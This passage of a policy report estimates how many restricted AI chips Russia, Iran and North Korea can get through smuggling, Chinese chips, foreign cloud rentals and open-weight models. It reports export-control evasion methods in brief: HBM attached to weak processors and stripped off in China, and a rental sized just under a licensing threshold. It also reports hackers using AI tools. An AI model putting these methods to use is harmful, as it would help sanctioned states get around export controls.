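Doubts about the cases change the estimate by a factor of about two, while the detection rate changes it by a factor of eight. The right-hand column is close to the range of 180,000 to 1.6 million from Epoch AI's full simulation.

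The researchers argue that investigators detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but it means one discovery can greatly change the estimated total. Without the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, the list would come to about 30,000 H100e, and a 25% detection rate would put the total at only 120,000.

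The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters found more than 70 distributors in one investigation and nearly 100 shops in another.

 

For 2024, the model assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle values, roughly 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. The model also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which brings the total to nearly 150,000. For the months of 2025 when Washington blocked sales of the H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed for China, the model allows for some sellers moving up to 40,000 chips a year. The *Financial Times* had reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in that period.

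The estimate from sellers has a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Averaging it with the estimate from known cases gives the published 660,000. The combined range starts at 290,000, higher than the bottom of either estimate, because two estimates are less likely to both be far too high or far too low. This reasoning works best if their errors are independent, but the two estimates draw on some of the same newspaper investigations. Epoch AI is "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, which seems too confident because its own estimate from known cases goes as low as 180,000.

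### Other counts

CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI have similar estimates of the number of smuggled chips, but the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI based its model of Chinese sellers on CNAS's.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100e, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 | 452,000 |
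| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is about 23% higher than the other two combined by chip count, and 47% higher in H100e. The gap is larger in H100e mostly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock claimed by sellers implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate their stock or advertise the same chips twice.

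Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reported in November 2026 that analysts put the number of banned Nvidia chips in China much higher, at up to 1.5 million. Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025 goes up to about 1.1 million chips, so both could be right only if the number smuggled by then was near the top of that range and heavy smuggling continued in 2026.

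At the other extreme, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, counted only chips that appear in public documents. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. If those chips cost the same as the ones the universities and institutes bought, about $30,000 each, the shipments would hold about 440. The combined total is about 500 chips, or 0.1% of Epoch AI's total. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. They are useful mainly as evidence that small purchases are common enough to appear in ordinary government records.

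### What this means for a smaller buyer

If smugglers moved 660,000 H100e into China, 1% of that would be 6,600, about two-thirds of the estimate for all of Russia and probably more than Iran has ever had. The smuggling networks are therefore big enough to supply all three countries. How much each country can get depends more on price, the risk sellers will accept, and competition from Chinese buyers than on the size of the networks.

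Smuggled servers in China sell for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. One trader's servers cost about $50 million and sold for $103 million. A broker who uses the name William arranged a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip. At that price 1,000 H100s would cost $50 million, which any of the three governments could afford. The FBI blames North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Even after laundering costs, that could pay for thousands of chips.

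Finding a willing seller is harder. A Chinese broker who sells to a Chinese company commits no crime under Chinese law, but risks American sanctions by selling to Iran and breaches UN sanctions by selling to North Korea. Since plenty of Chinese customers will pay well above list price, most brokers have little reason to take that risk, and those who do will probably charge more.

Repairs are another problem. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) reports that China has enough smuggled chips to support independent repair shops, which salvage parts from dead circuit boards and modify banned chips by hand. Nvidia has even helped with some smuggled equipment. William's order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the customer had installed the servers properly. A cluster in Tehran or Pyongyang has no such help nearby. Its owner would have to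 keep spare servers, send broken ones back through the smugglers or accept that the cluster will shrink as servers fail.

### Russia's suppliers

The largest known shipment of AI chips to Russia came from India. Between April and August 2024, a Mumbai drug company, Shreya Life Sciences, exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia, according to trade data reported in Bloomberg's *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024). Records show that 998 of them contained H100s, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). The model holds eight chips, so those servers would have contained about 8,000 H100s.

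That is a large addition for Russia, whose data centres had about 10,000 GPUs in early 2025. If that count includes the Indian shipment and the rest were A100s, the country had about 8,600 H100e at the time, near the top of the 3,200 to 10,000 range. In that case, a single supplier may have provided most of Russia's AI computing power.

A single cluster of 8,000 H100s with fast connections could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at 35% of peak speed. But the servers went to two trading companies, Main Chain and I.S., according to TechSpot, and traders normally resell to several customers. The declared price was about $260,000 a server, or $32,500 a chip, though the final buyers probably paid more.

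Later evidence shows a much more scattered trade. In December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported, based on customs records, that more than 300 companies had sold Nvidia products to Russia since the 2022 invasion. Many were in China, and others in Thailand, Serbia, the United Arab Emirates and Finland. Most appeared in the records only once, and nearly 80 are now on American or EU sanctions lists. The head of one Finnish supplier faces charges of violating sanctions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* (2026).

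Yle's total of at least $108 million is incomplete, because the Indian servers alone were worth about $300 million. One likely reason is that customs forms listed them as Dell servers, not as Nvidia products. Other customs data have similar gaps. Official Russian imports of Intel processors fell by 95% in 2024, while the Russian computer maker Rikor said it had bought 120,000 processors that year, about 30% more than the year before.

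Some of the Nvidia products in Russia are also useless for training large models. Ukrainian investigators have found Jetson Orin modules, small computers that Nvidia sells for robots and similar devices, in a Russian cruise missile and in drones. The modules let a weapon recognise targets, but they add almost nothing to Russia's data centres.

Russia has also bought H100s and H200s from China through shell companies, according to an investigation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus that RBC-Ukraine summarised. When the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed broke, Chinese middlemen ran short of stock and tried to order from an American IT company, which refused because it feared prosecution. The account rests on one investigation, but a shortage would fit the Russian supplier's warning in October that demand for GPU servers exceeded supply. If Russia depends on the Chinese black market, a crackdown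 on smuggling to China also cuts supplies to Russia.

### Iran and North Korea

Iran has bought restricted electronics through traders in the region for decades. The US Treasury has repeatedly sanctioned companies in the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Hong Kong and mainland China for supplying parts for Iranian drones and missiles. DCD described Iran's Simurgh supercomputer as built with black-market technology, but the best-known cases involve drone and missile parts, not large orders of data-centre GPUs. The same traders could probably handle a few hundred AI chips, but there is no public evidence that Iran has received anything like the Indian shipment to Russia.

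North Korea does nearly all its recorded trade with China, so China is the most likely source of its chips. The gaming cards that its scientists mention are easy to buy in Chinese shops and small enough to carry across the border in a suitcase. A server with eight H100s weighs well over 100 kilograms and needs a lorry, a reliable power supply and probably officials on both sides who are willing to let it through. North Korea may still have data-centre chips, but these obstacles help explain why its known hardware is so modest. Russia has become a close military partner since 2024 and could be a second source, though it is short of AI chips itself.

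### Enforcement and tracking

American prosecutors brought several cases in 2026 besides the Super Micro case. In March they charged a Chinese national and two Americans with trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and ship them to China through Thailand, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* (2026). Shao faces up to 30 years in prison if convicted, but Shao and Chang are out of reach, and a long sentence does little to deter someone who never enters the United States.

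Nvidia has stopped selling to Megaspeed and created two senior posts and a board committee for compliance and security. It has also developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, according to *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang told senators that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the level of a "customer's customer's customer". That is true of many small sales, but Megaspeed and Company-1 bought directly from Nvidia or from server makers, so their suppliers knew who they were selling to.

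The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few resources to stop chip smuggling. The smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, according to CNAS, while BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcing export controls. CNAS supported the White House's request to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. It also proposed rewards for whistleblowers, stricter checks by chip companies, more intelligence work on smuggling, and a rule requiring sellers to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or transferred.

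CNAS's most technical proposal is to make owners prove periodically that their chips are not in China. One way is to time a chip's replies to a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Dubai within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of Dubai. The round trip to Tehran, about 1,200 kilometres away, would take at least 12 milliseconds. If each chip signs its replies with a secret key stored in its hardware, a replica with a copied serial number cannot produce a valid reply.

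A smuggled chip can stay offline, but the seller would then see that it had stopped reporting and could refuse the customer's next order. Losing future orders would have seriously threatened Megaspeed, which kept buying for years. It would matter much less to a shell company that planned to order only once, like most of the 300 sellers that Yle found in the Russian records.

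## Chinese-made chips and computing power rented abroad

A Russian bank or an Iranian university that can't get smuggled Nvidia chips can buy chips made in China or rent time on chips in another country. China relies heavily on both, and Chinese companies want more of each than they can get.

### What limits Huawei

Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI chips. The two main parts of an AI chip are the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which store the model's weights and feed them to the die. Export controls make both parts hard for Huawei to get.

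SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, now makes most of the logic dies. It cannot buy the machines that print the finest patterns, so it prints each layer in several passes on older ones. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Larger dies are more likely to contain defects, which is probably why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in last year's Ascend 910C to two of about 400 in this year's Ascend 950. The 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

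Memory is the tighter limit this year. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only just begun producing HBM. Huawei has therefore given half of this year's chips a slower but more plentiful memory. These chips, called the 950PR, are meant for processing a model's input, which needs less memory speed than generating its output.

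Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output as follows. The split in the last column applies its conversion method to each type of chip.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower type, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
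| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **880,000** |

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is under 4% of that, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Over 40% of Huawei's total depends on foreign memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

Even the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are in doubt. No Chinese maker had HBM in volume by late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without saying who made it. Without those chips, the total would fall to about 760,000 H100e. Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge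 Samsung and SK hynix* (TechNode, 2026). A better design would not by itself relieve the shortage, which is in manufacturing.

Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays this from the technology news site The Information, along with an account of how the memory gets into China. American rules ban exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on its own but control finished packages according to their processors. One smuggler therefore has packaging firms attach the memory to processors too weak for data centres. Couriers carry the packages into the mainland from Hong Kong, and workshops heat them until the memory comes off. Many stacks crack along the way. The account relies on anonymous dealers and has no shipment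 figures, but a broker's claim that a unit now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year ago, is consistent with the shortage.

Huawei raised the indicated price of the 950DT by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). One broker's Chinese customer paid $50,000 for each smuggled H100, server included. The H100 is about twice as fast as the 950DT, so at that price it costs less for the same speed.

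### Sber joins the queue

On 20 May 2026, during President Vladimir Putin's visit to China, Sber's Herman Gref told Russian state television that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. Bryanski reported for Reuters that Gref did not say which ones. The most likely candidate was the Ascend 950, which ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were rushing to order.

ByteDance alone had ordered $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's 950PR chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. Each chip takes about eight months to produce, so Huawei could not quickly make more for a late customer. In September, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad. Gref said that month that a lack of computing power was holding Russian models back and that Chinese companies had no such limit, according to Kommersant. Huawei's orders suggest that Chinese companies are also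 short of chips, though they have far more than Sber.

One percent of Huawei's production this year, 15,000 chips or about 8,800 H100e, would nearly double Russia's estimated stock. At the price of a 950DT, those chips would cost about $560 million. Russian customers spent 62.7 billion roubles, or roughly $770 million, on AI accelerators in 2025, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*. Sber could probably pay for the chips if the Russian state helped.

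Sber could not easily replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's Ascend chips. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Bryanski and Fabrichnaya in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states* that almost all AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and that any alternative would struggle to set a new standard. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Sber would have less help than DeepSeek had, and Ascend chips would be more useful to it for running models than for training them, especially if it got the 950PR.

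### The risk for a Chinese seller

A Chinese company that sells to Russia can lose more than the sale is worth. Secondary sanctions punish a foreign firm for dealing with a sanctioned one, often by cutting it off from American banks. The United States put Sber under full blocking sanctions in April 2022, so any large sale to it carries that risk. Washington can also use export controls. In March 2022, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to essentially shut down SMIC if it supplied Russia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank.

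The threat is believable because of what happened to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. ZTE admitted in 2017 that it had illegally shipped American equipment to Iran. The next year Washington decided ZTE had broken its settlement and banned American companies from supplying it. Within weeks ZTE halted its main operations. It survived only because President Trump agreed to a new deal.

Huawei has less to lose, since the United States has restricted its suppliers since 2019. Even so, it paused its Russian technology business in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC still needs foreign equipment, and Chinese banks need dollars. In May 2025 the United States warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach export controls, because their design and production relied on American technology. It later softened this to a general warning about the risks of Chinese chips, according to Fortune (2025).

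Iran and North Korea would find it harder than Russia to persuade China to sell them chips. Neither is as valuable a partner to Beijing, and a sale to North Korea would breach UN sanctions that China voted for. There is no public evidence that either country has received Ascend chips in quantity.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Many critics think the controls have created the competitor they were supposed to prevent. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called them a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50%.

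This argument is strongest for software. Chinese laboratories prefer Nvidia chips, but when they can't get them, they have to make Ascend chips work, and their engineers find faults that Huawei can then fix. Better Ascend chips attract more users, who find more faults. Epoch AI calls this a flywheel and notes that much of Nvidia's software lead came from the same kind of feedback. The shortage also raises the prices that Chinese chipmakers can charge, which should help pay for new factories.

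The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has published some of the strongest figures showing Huawei falling behind Nvidia. In December 2025, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared the two companies' published plans. The best American chips were then about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and under those plans they would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Even on production assumptions that McGuire considered very aggressive, Huawei would make only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

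McGuire's aggressive case for 2025 assumed 800,000 Huawei chips, four times the US government's estimate, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. But many of those chips contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so they are weak evidence of self-sufficiency. McGuire's 4% for 2026 is also close to Epoch AI's estimate.

Whether American chip sales to China would slow Huawei depends partly on what is holding Huawei back. Sales could slow it if it were short of customers, but it can sell every chip it makes and is short of memory and good dies. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) makes this argument and adds that Beijing would reserve part of the market for Chinese chips anyway. Later events support the second point. When Washington cleared the H200 for sale in January 2026, Chinese customs officers were reportedly told to keep it out. Mishel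 Kondi, an analyst at C4ADS, points out that China announced its self-sufficiency drive, Made in China 2025, in 2015, well before the chip controls.

This seems right for the next few years. The software argument is stronger over a longer period, because Chinese engineers will keep whatever they learn about Ascend even if Nvidia returns. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but up to 20 times what Huawei makes now. A few percent of Huawei's 2030 output would be a very large supply for Russia.

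### How much American policy sets the gap

IFP estimated how much new AI computing power the United States and China would each gain in 2026 under different export rules. Its scenarios include the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip with half the performance of the flagship B300 at about half the price.

| Scenario for 2026 | American lead |
|---|---|
| Full ban, no smuggling | 31 times |
| Full ban, with 4% of American chips smuggled | 11 to 12 times |
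| B30A sold to China at Nvidia's old market share | 4 times or less |
| B30A and similar chips from every American maker sold freely | None; China gains 1.1 times as much |

IFP assumes that American companies will make chips equal to 6.89 million B300s, that three-quarters of them will stay in the United States, and that China will make the equivalent of 167,000. Dividing 5.17 million by 167,000 gives the top figure, a 31-fold American lead. If smugglers take 4% of American production, China gains another 276,000, more than it makes itself, and the lead falls to 11-fold.

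These figures are sensitive to the estimate of Chinese production. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone comes to about 230,000 B300s, which would cut the lead under a full ban from 31 times to about 22 times. American policy still affects the lead much more than this correction does.

Trump declined to allow the B30A, and few of the H200s that he did allow have arrived, so 2026 has been closest to the second row. The rule on H200s could have changed that. In March IFP estimated that it would permit up to a million of them, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself this year. On Epoch AI's more recent figures, a million H200s would only slightly exceed Huawei's output, but that would still have been a huge addition.

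American policy towards China also affects Russia indirectly. If Chinese companies could buy good Nvidia chips freely, they would need fewer of Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei might have some to spare for Sber. Strict controls keep Chinese demand for Huawei's chips high.

### Renting chips abroad

IFP's ratios leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at about a million H100e. Such rentals were generally legal because American export controls have traditionally applied to the transfer of goods and technology. A customer who rents time on a chip in Malaysia sends in data and gets results back, but the chip itself is not transferred.

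Most of the capacity in ChinaTalk's estimate is in Southeast Asia. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in the region. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use these chips for large training runs because of the delay in communicating with China. A reader replied that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right that the delay matters less, because training needs fast links between the chips, while engineers in Beijing only need to send instructions and check the results.

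The November 2026 licensing rule for data centres makes such rentals harder. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until about mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so most of the million H100e may still be available now. How much is available in March will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

Russia, Iran and North Korea had much less access to begin with. The American embargoes on Iran and North Korea cover cloud services as well as goods. An exception allows tools that help ordinary Iranians communicate online, but not renting chips to the Iranian state. The rules for Russia are less complete. American companies may not deal with Sber, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped taking new Russian cloud customers in March 2022. The EU banned the sale of high-performance computing services to Russia in October 2025. A data centre in Dubai or Shanghai is not directly subject to these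 bans, but it risks secondary sanctions if it serves these countries.

There is little public evidence about what the three states rent. Russia lost its best-known AI data centre abroad in 2024, when Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business and kept the site in Finland. No one has published a count of Russian rentals since then. In the closest documented North Korean case, the security company Mandiant judged in 2023 that a hacking group had probably rented cryptocurrency mining capacity online to launder stolen coins. Mining machines are useless for AI, but the case suggests that North Koreans can rent computing power under false names. North Korean IT workers have also used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies, with accomplices in the United States keeping their work laptops.

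The same methods could work for AI chips. A front company that rents 700 H100s stays just below the November rule's threshold of about 760. The rental would cost about $14 million a year, at roughly $20,000 a chip, and the chips could run 43 copies of a model with 700 billion weights. In 100 days they could instead do about 2 × 10^24 operations of training, more than Yandex's Chervonenkis can. Ten such rentals in unconnected data centres would provide nearly as many chips as the 8,000 H100s that Russia got through India, although the chips couldn't all work together on one training run. A provider can also cut the customer off at any time and may be able to see what the customer is doing, so a weapons laboratory would probably prefer its own chips, even poor ones.

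Finding such customers depends on cloud companies checking their identities. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers, but never put it into force. ChinaTalk recommends both these checks and the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote use of a chip, so that BIS could regulate the rental itself.

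A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Two House members introduced it in June. It would protect companies that report a suspicious customer, but a provider that wanted to keep the customer could choose not to report it.

In August two senators proposed a package of four bills on technology controls, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). One would require the government to assess China's chips, data centres and computing capacity every year for three years. The assessment would not cover Russia, Iran or North Korea, whose computing power is much harder to estimate.

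## Downloading open-weight models

Russia, Iran and North Korea can get models much more easily than chips. Chinese companies regularly publish the weights of strong models. One of the strongest is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts K3 four to five months behind the best public American models at the time. Any state that could run K3 that summer therefore had an access lag of under half a year.

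### Downloading and compressing

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The files, released on 27 July 2026, total 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026). They take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, and they fit on a portable drive that someone could carry into Pyongyang, or into Iran during an internet blackout.

The licence for Moonshot's K3 is not an obstacle to military use. Moonshot asks cloud companies with revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement before they resell access to the model, according to the newsletter Interconnected, but this doesn't apply to an army that runs it on its own servers.

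Memory is the hard part of running K3. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fills 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. At 4 bits, they take up 1.4 terabytes, or 18 H100s. The actual 4-bit files are a little larger because some parts of the model stay at higher precision, so the weights alone fill 20 H100s.

Storing a model's weights in fewer bits rounds them off and usually makes the model somewhat worse. K3's users download weights that Moonshot has already compressed, and they avoid most of this loss because Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights during the later stages of training, according to NVIDIA (2026).

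K3 does less arithmetic than its size suggests. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights sit in separate groups, called experts, and only a few experts work on any one token (a word or piece of a word). K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, or about 104 billion parameters. This saves computing power but not memory. All the experts have to stay loaded because the next token may need any of them, as a developer's post on DEV Community explains for an earlier Kimi model.

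### Running a copy

A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular free program for running models, describes K3 as barely fitting on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each. Running it on the slightly older B200 takes at least 16 chips.

Most of the good chips in Russia are older than that. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* gives a recipe for running each copy of the model on 32 H200s. Together they have about 4.5 terabytes of memory, nearly three times the size of the weights and as much as 56 H100s. Three servers with eight H100s each could barely hold the model, with little memory left for long documents or many users. According to the cloud company Thunder Compute, H100s and H200s also have to convert the weights out of their 4-bit format as they run, which slows them down.

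Running a copy of K3 therefore takes between 24 H100s, which is a tight fit, and 56, which is comfortable. At the $50,000 a chip that one smuggler's customer in China paid, those chips would cost $1.2 million to $2.8 million. Spheron, another cloud company, says that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips and that the files for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, are the same size.

Kimi K3 can run on chips other than Nvidia's. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set of instructions for running the model on different hardware, links to a version for Huawei's Ascend chips. If Sber ever gets the Huawei chips it wants, its engineers won't have to convert the model themselves.

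### What fits on gaming cards

Smaller models need far fewer chips. The table shows how many chips are needed to hold the weights of four models at 4 bits per parameter, excluding the extra memory needed to process text. The figures for the two Kimi models are based on published sizes, and the others are calculated from parameter counts.

| Model | Size of weights | H100s (80 GB) | Top gaming cards (32 GB) | RTX 2070s (8 GB) |
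|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 billion parameters | 16 GB | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6, about 1 trillion | 630 GB | 8 | 20 | 79 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 20 | 49 | 195 |

One good gaming card can hold a useful model, but not one close to the strongest. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a single top gaming card matched frontier performance from 6 to 12 months earlier. However, the benchmarks were largely exam-style questions, on which small models do relatively well. These models probably do worse on long tasks, such as working on a large program for hours. The leading open models have also become much larger since then.

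Some hardware options fall between a gaming card and a data centre. A user commenting on Hugging Face's *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3* suggests linking 16 of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers, each with 128 gigabytes of memory. Together they could hold K3, but they would be slow and could serve only a few people. They would appeal to a hostile government because desktop computers are easier to smuggle than 100-kilogram servers.

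### Adapting a model

A downloaded model's language skills and factual knowledge depend on its maker's training data. A new owner can train it further on local text, but this takes more hardware than running it. A common rule of thumb for training all of a model's weights is 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips must store a precise copy of each weight and running records of how to change it. A model with 32 billion parameters therefore needs about 500 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight H100s, while K3 needs 45 terabytes, or 560 H100s.

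Yandex's Chervonenkis, with almost 1,600 chips, has enough memory to fine-tune all of Kimi K3's weights, but no known machine in Iran or North Korea does. Training a small add-on while leaving the original weights unchanged takes little more memory than running the model. The software is also free. On the day Moonshot published K3, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced a tool for training it further with reinforcement learning.

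### T-Bank's Russian models on a Chinese base

T-Bank, formerly Tinkoff, is the clearest example of this approach in Russia. In late 2024 it published two language models, T-lite and T-Pro, built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its engineers continued the pretraining with Russian web pages, books, code and the bank's own data, then trained the models to follow instructions. For T-Pro 2.0 they switched to the newer Qwen 3. The Russia Program reports T-Bank's claim that building on existing models saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch, but it cites no source.

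The claim is easy to believe. Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a version with 32 billion parameters, about the size of T-Pro, would have needed:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

By using an open-weight model, T-Bank avoided a computing job that would have occupied Chervonenkis, Russia's best-documented AI cluster, for about 230 days. A job a tenth that size would take the cluster about 23 days.

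T-Bank still can't make its next model without Alibaba. Most of T-Pro's ability comes from Alibaba's work, so the model is better evidence of Russia's access lag than of its training lag. The Russia Program adds that some prominent models from Yandex and Sber reportedly also began as Chinese ones.

Since 2016 Russia has kept a register of domestic software, which government bodies must generally prefer. The rules limited foreign ownership and licence payments abroad but let developers use open-source code from any country, so a product built on a free Chinese model could count as Russian. In March 2026 the government introduced separate criteria for AI software, partly to distinguish genuinely Russian products from those that only meet the formal requirements.

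### Iran's platform and North Korea's hackers

Iran's national AI platform also uses open-source technology. In March 2025 Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads one of the research institutes behind it, said that the platform didn't connect to any foreign company's models, according to Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations*. Iranian officials did not say which models they had started from.

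After the April 2026 airstrike on Sharif University, the platform's engineers can download an open model again in hours, but they can't as easily replace the servers, or any Persian-language data and adapted versions of the model they hadn't copied elsewhere.

Iranian hackers seem to use American online AI services a great deal. One group used Google's Gemini to help develop its tools, and another used ChatGPT to refine a script for deleting a company's databases, according to Recorded Future. Its analysts think AI sped up what Iran could already do but didn't give it new abilities. But most of this evidence comes from Google, OpenAI and other companies that monitor their own services, and they can't see what people do with downloaded models, so Iran may be using open models much more than the public record suggests.

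Direct evidence of local use is rare, but some comes from North Korea. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians published traces from a server belonging to Kimsuky, a hacking group that works for North Korean military intelligence. The hackers had installed three programs for running language models on their own machines. They had started at least one of them, because it had created a security key that it generates only on first launch. Another had a database for searching documents with a model's help. The hackers had also saved Korean-language tutorials and a copy of Whisper, an open model from OpenAI that turns speech into text.

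North Korean hackers seem to have searched stolen files with an AI model running on their own server. Investigators reconstructed a request asking an AI system to look through documents for passwords and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets, according to the newsletter article *The Offline Turn* (cyberwarrior76, 2026). The article warns that the findings rest on one company's evidence, which nobody has independently confirmed. It also suggests that the hackers run their own model because American companies keep closing North Korean accounts and publishing what the hackers typed, which nobody can do to a model on the hackers' server.

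Genians found no sign that the group had trained or adapted a model, and described its activity as research and learning. This kind of work needs very little hardware. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on just one of the gaming cards that North Korean scientists have mentioned, and can sort stolen documents reasonably well.

### Few copies

Russia could run about 180 copies of K3 comfortably on 10,000 chips like the H100, or about 400 with fewer chips per copy. Iran could run between 18 and 41 copies on 1,000 such chips. A thousand RTX 2070s could hold the weights of five copies, but these would be almost too slow to use. A company with a million H100s could run about 18,000 copies comfortably.

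vLLM's instructions include a test of one copy of K3 on 16 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, with up to 56 agents working at once. If each of Russia's 180 copies matched that, the country could run about 10,000 agents. This estimate is too high, because H100s are slower and the government would have to take every chip from its current owner and connect them in groups of 56. Many Russian chips are in single servers, and a server with eight H100s can't hold K3.

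Ten thousand agents would be plenty for the intelligence services and much of the arms industry, but a company with a million H100s could run about a million.

### Bias and missing safeguards

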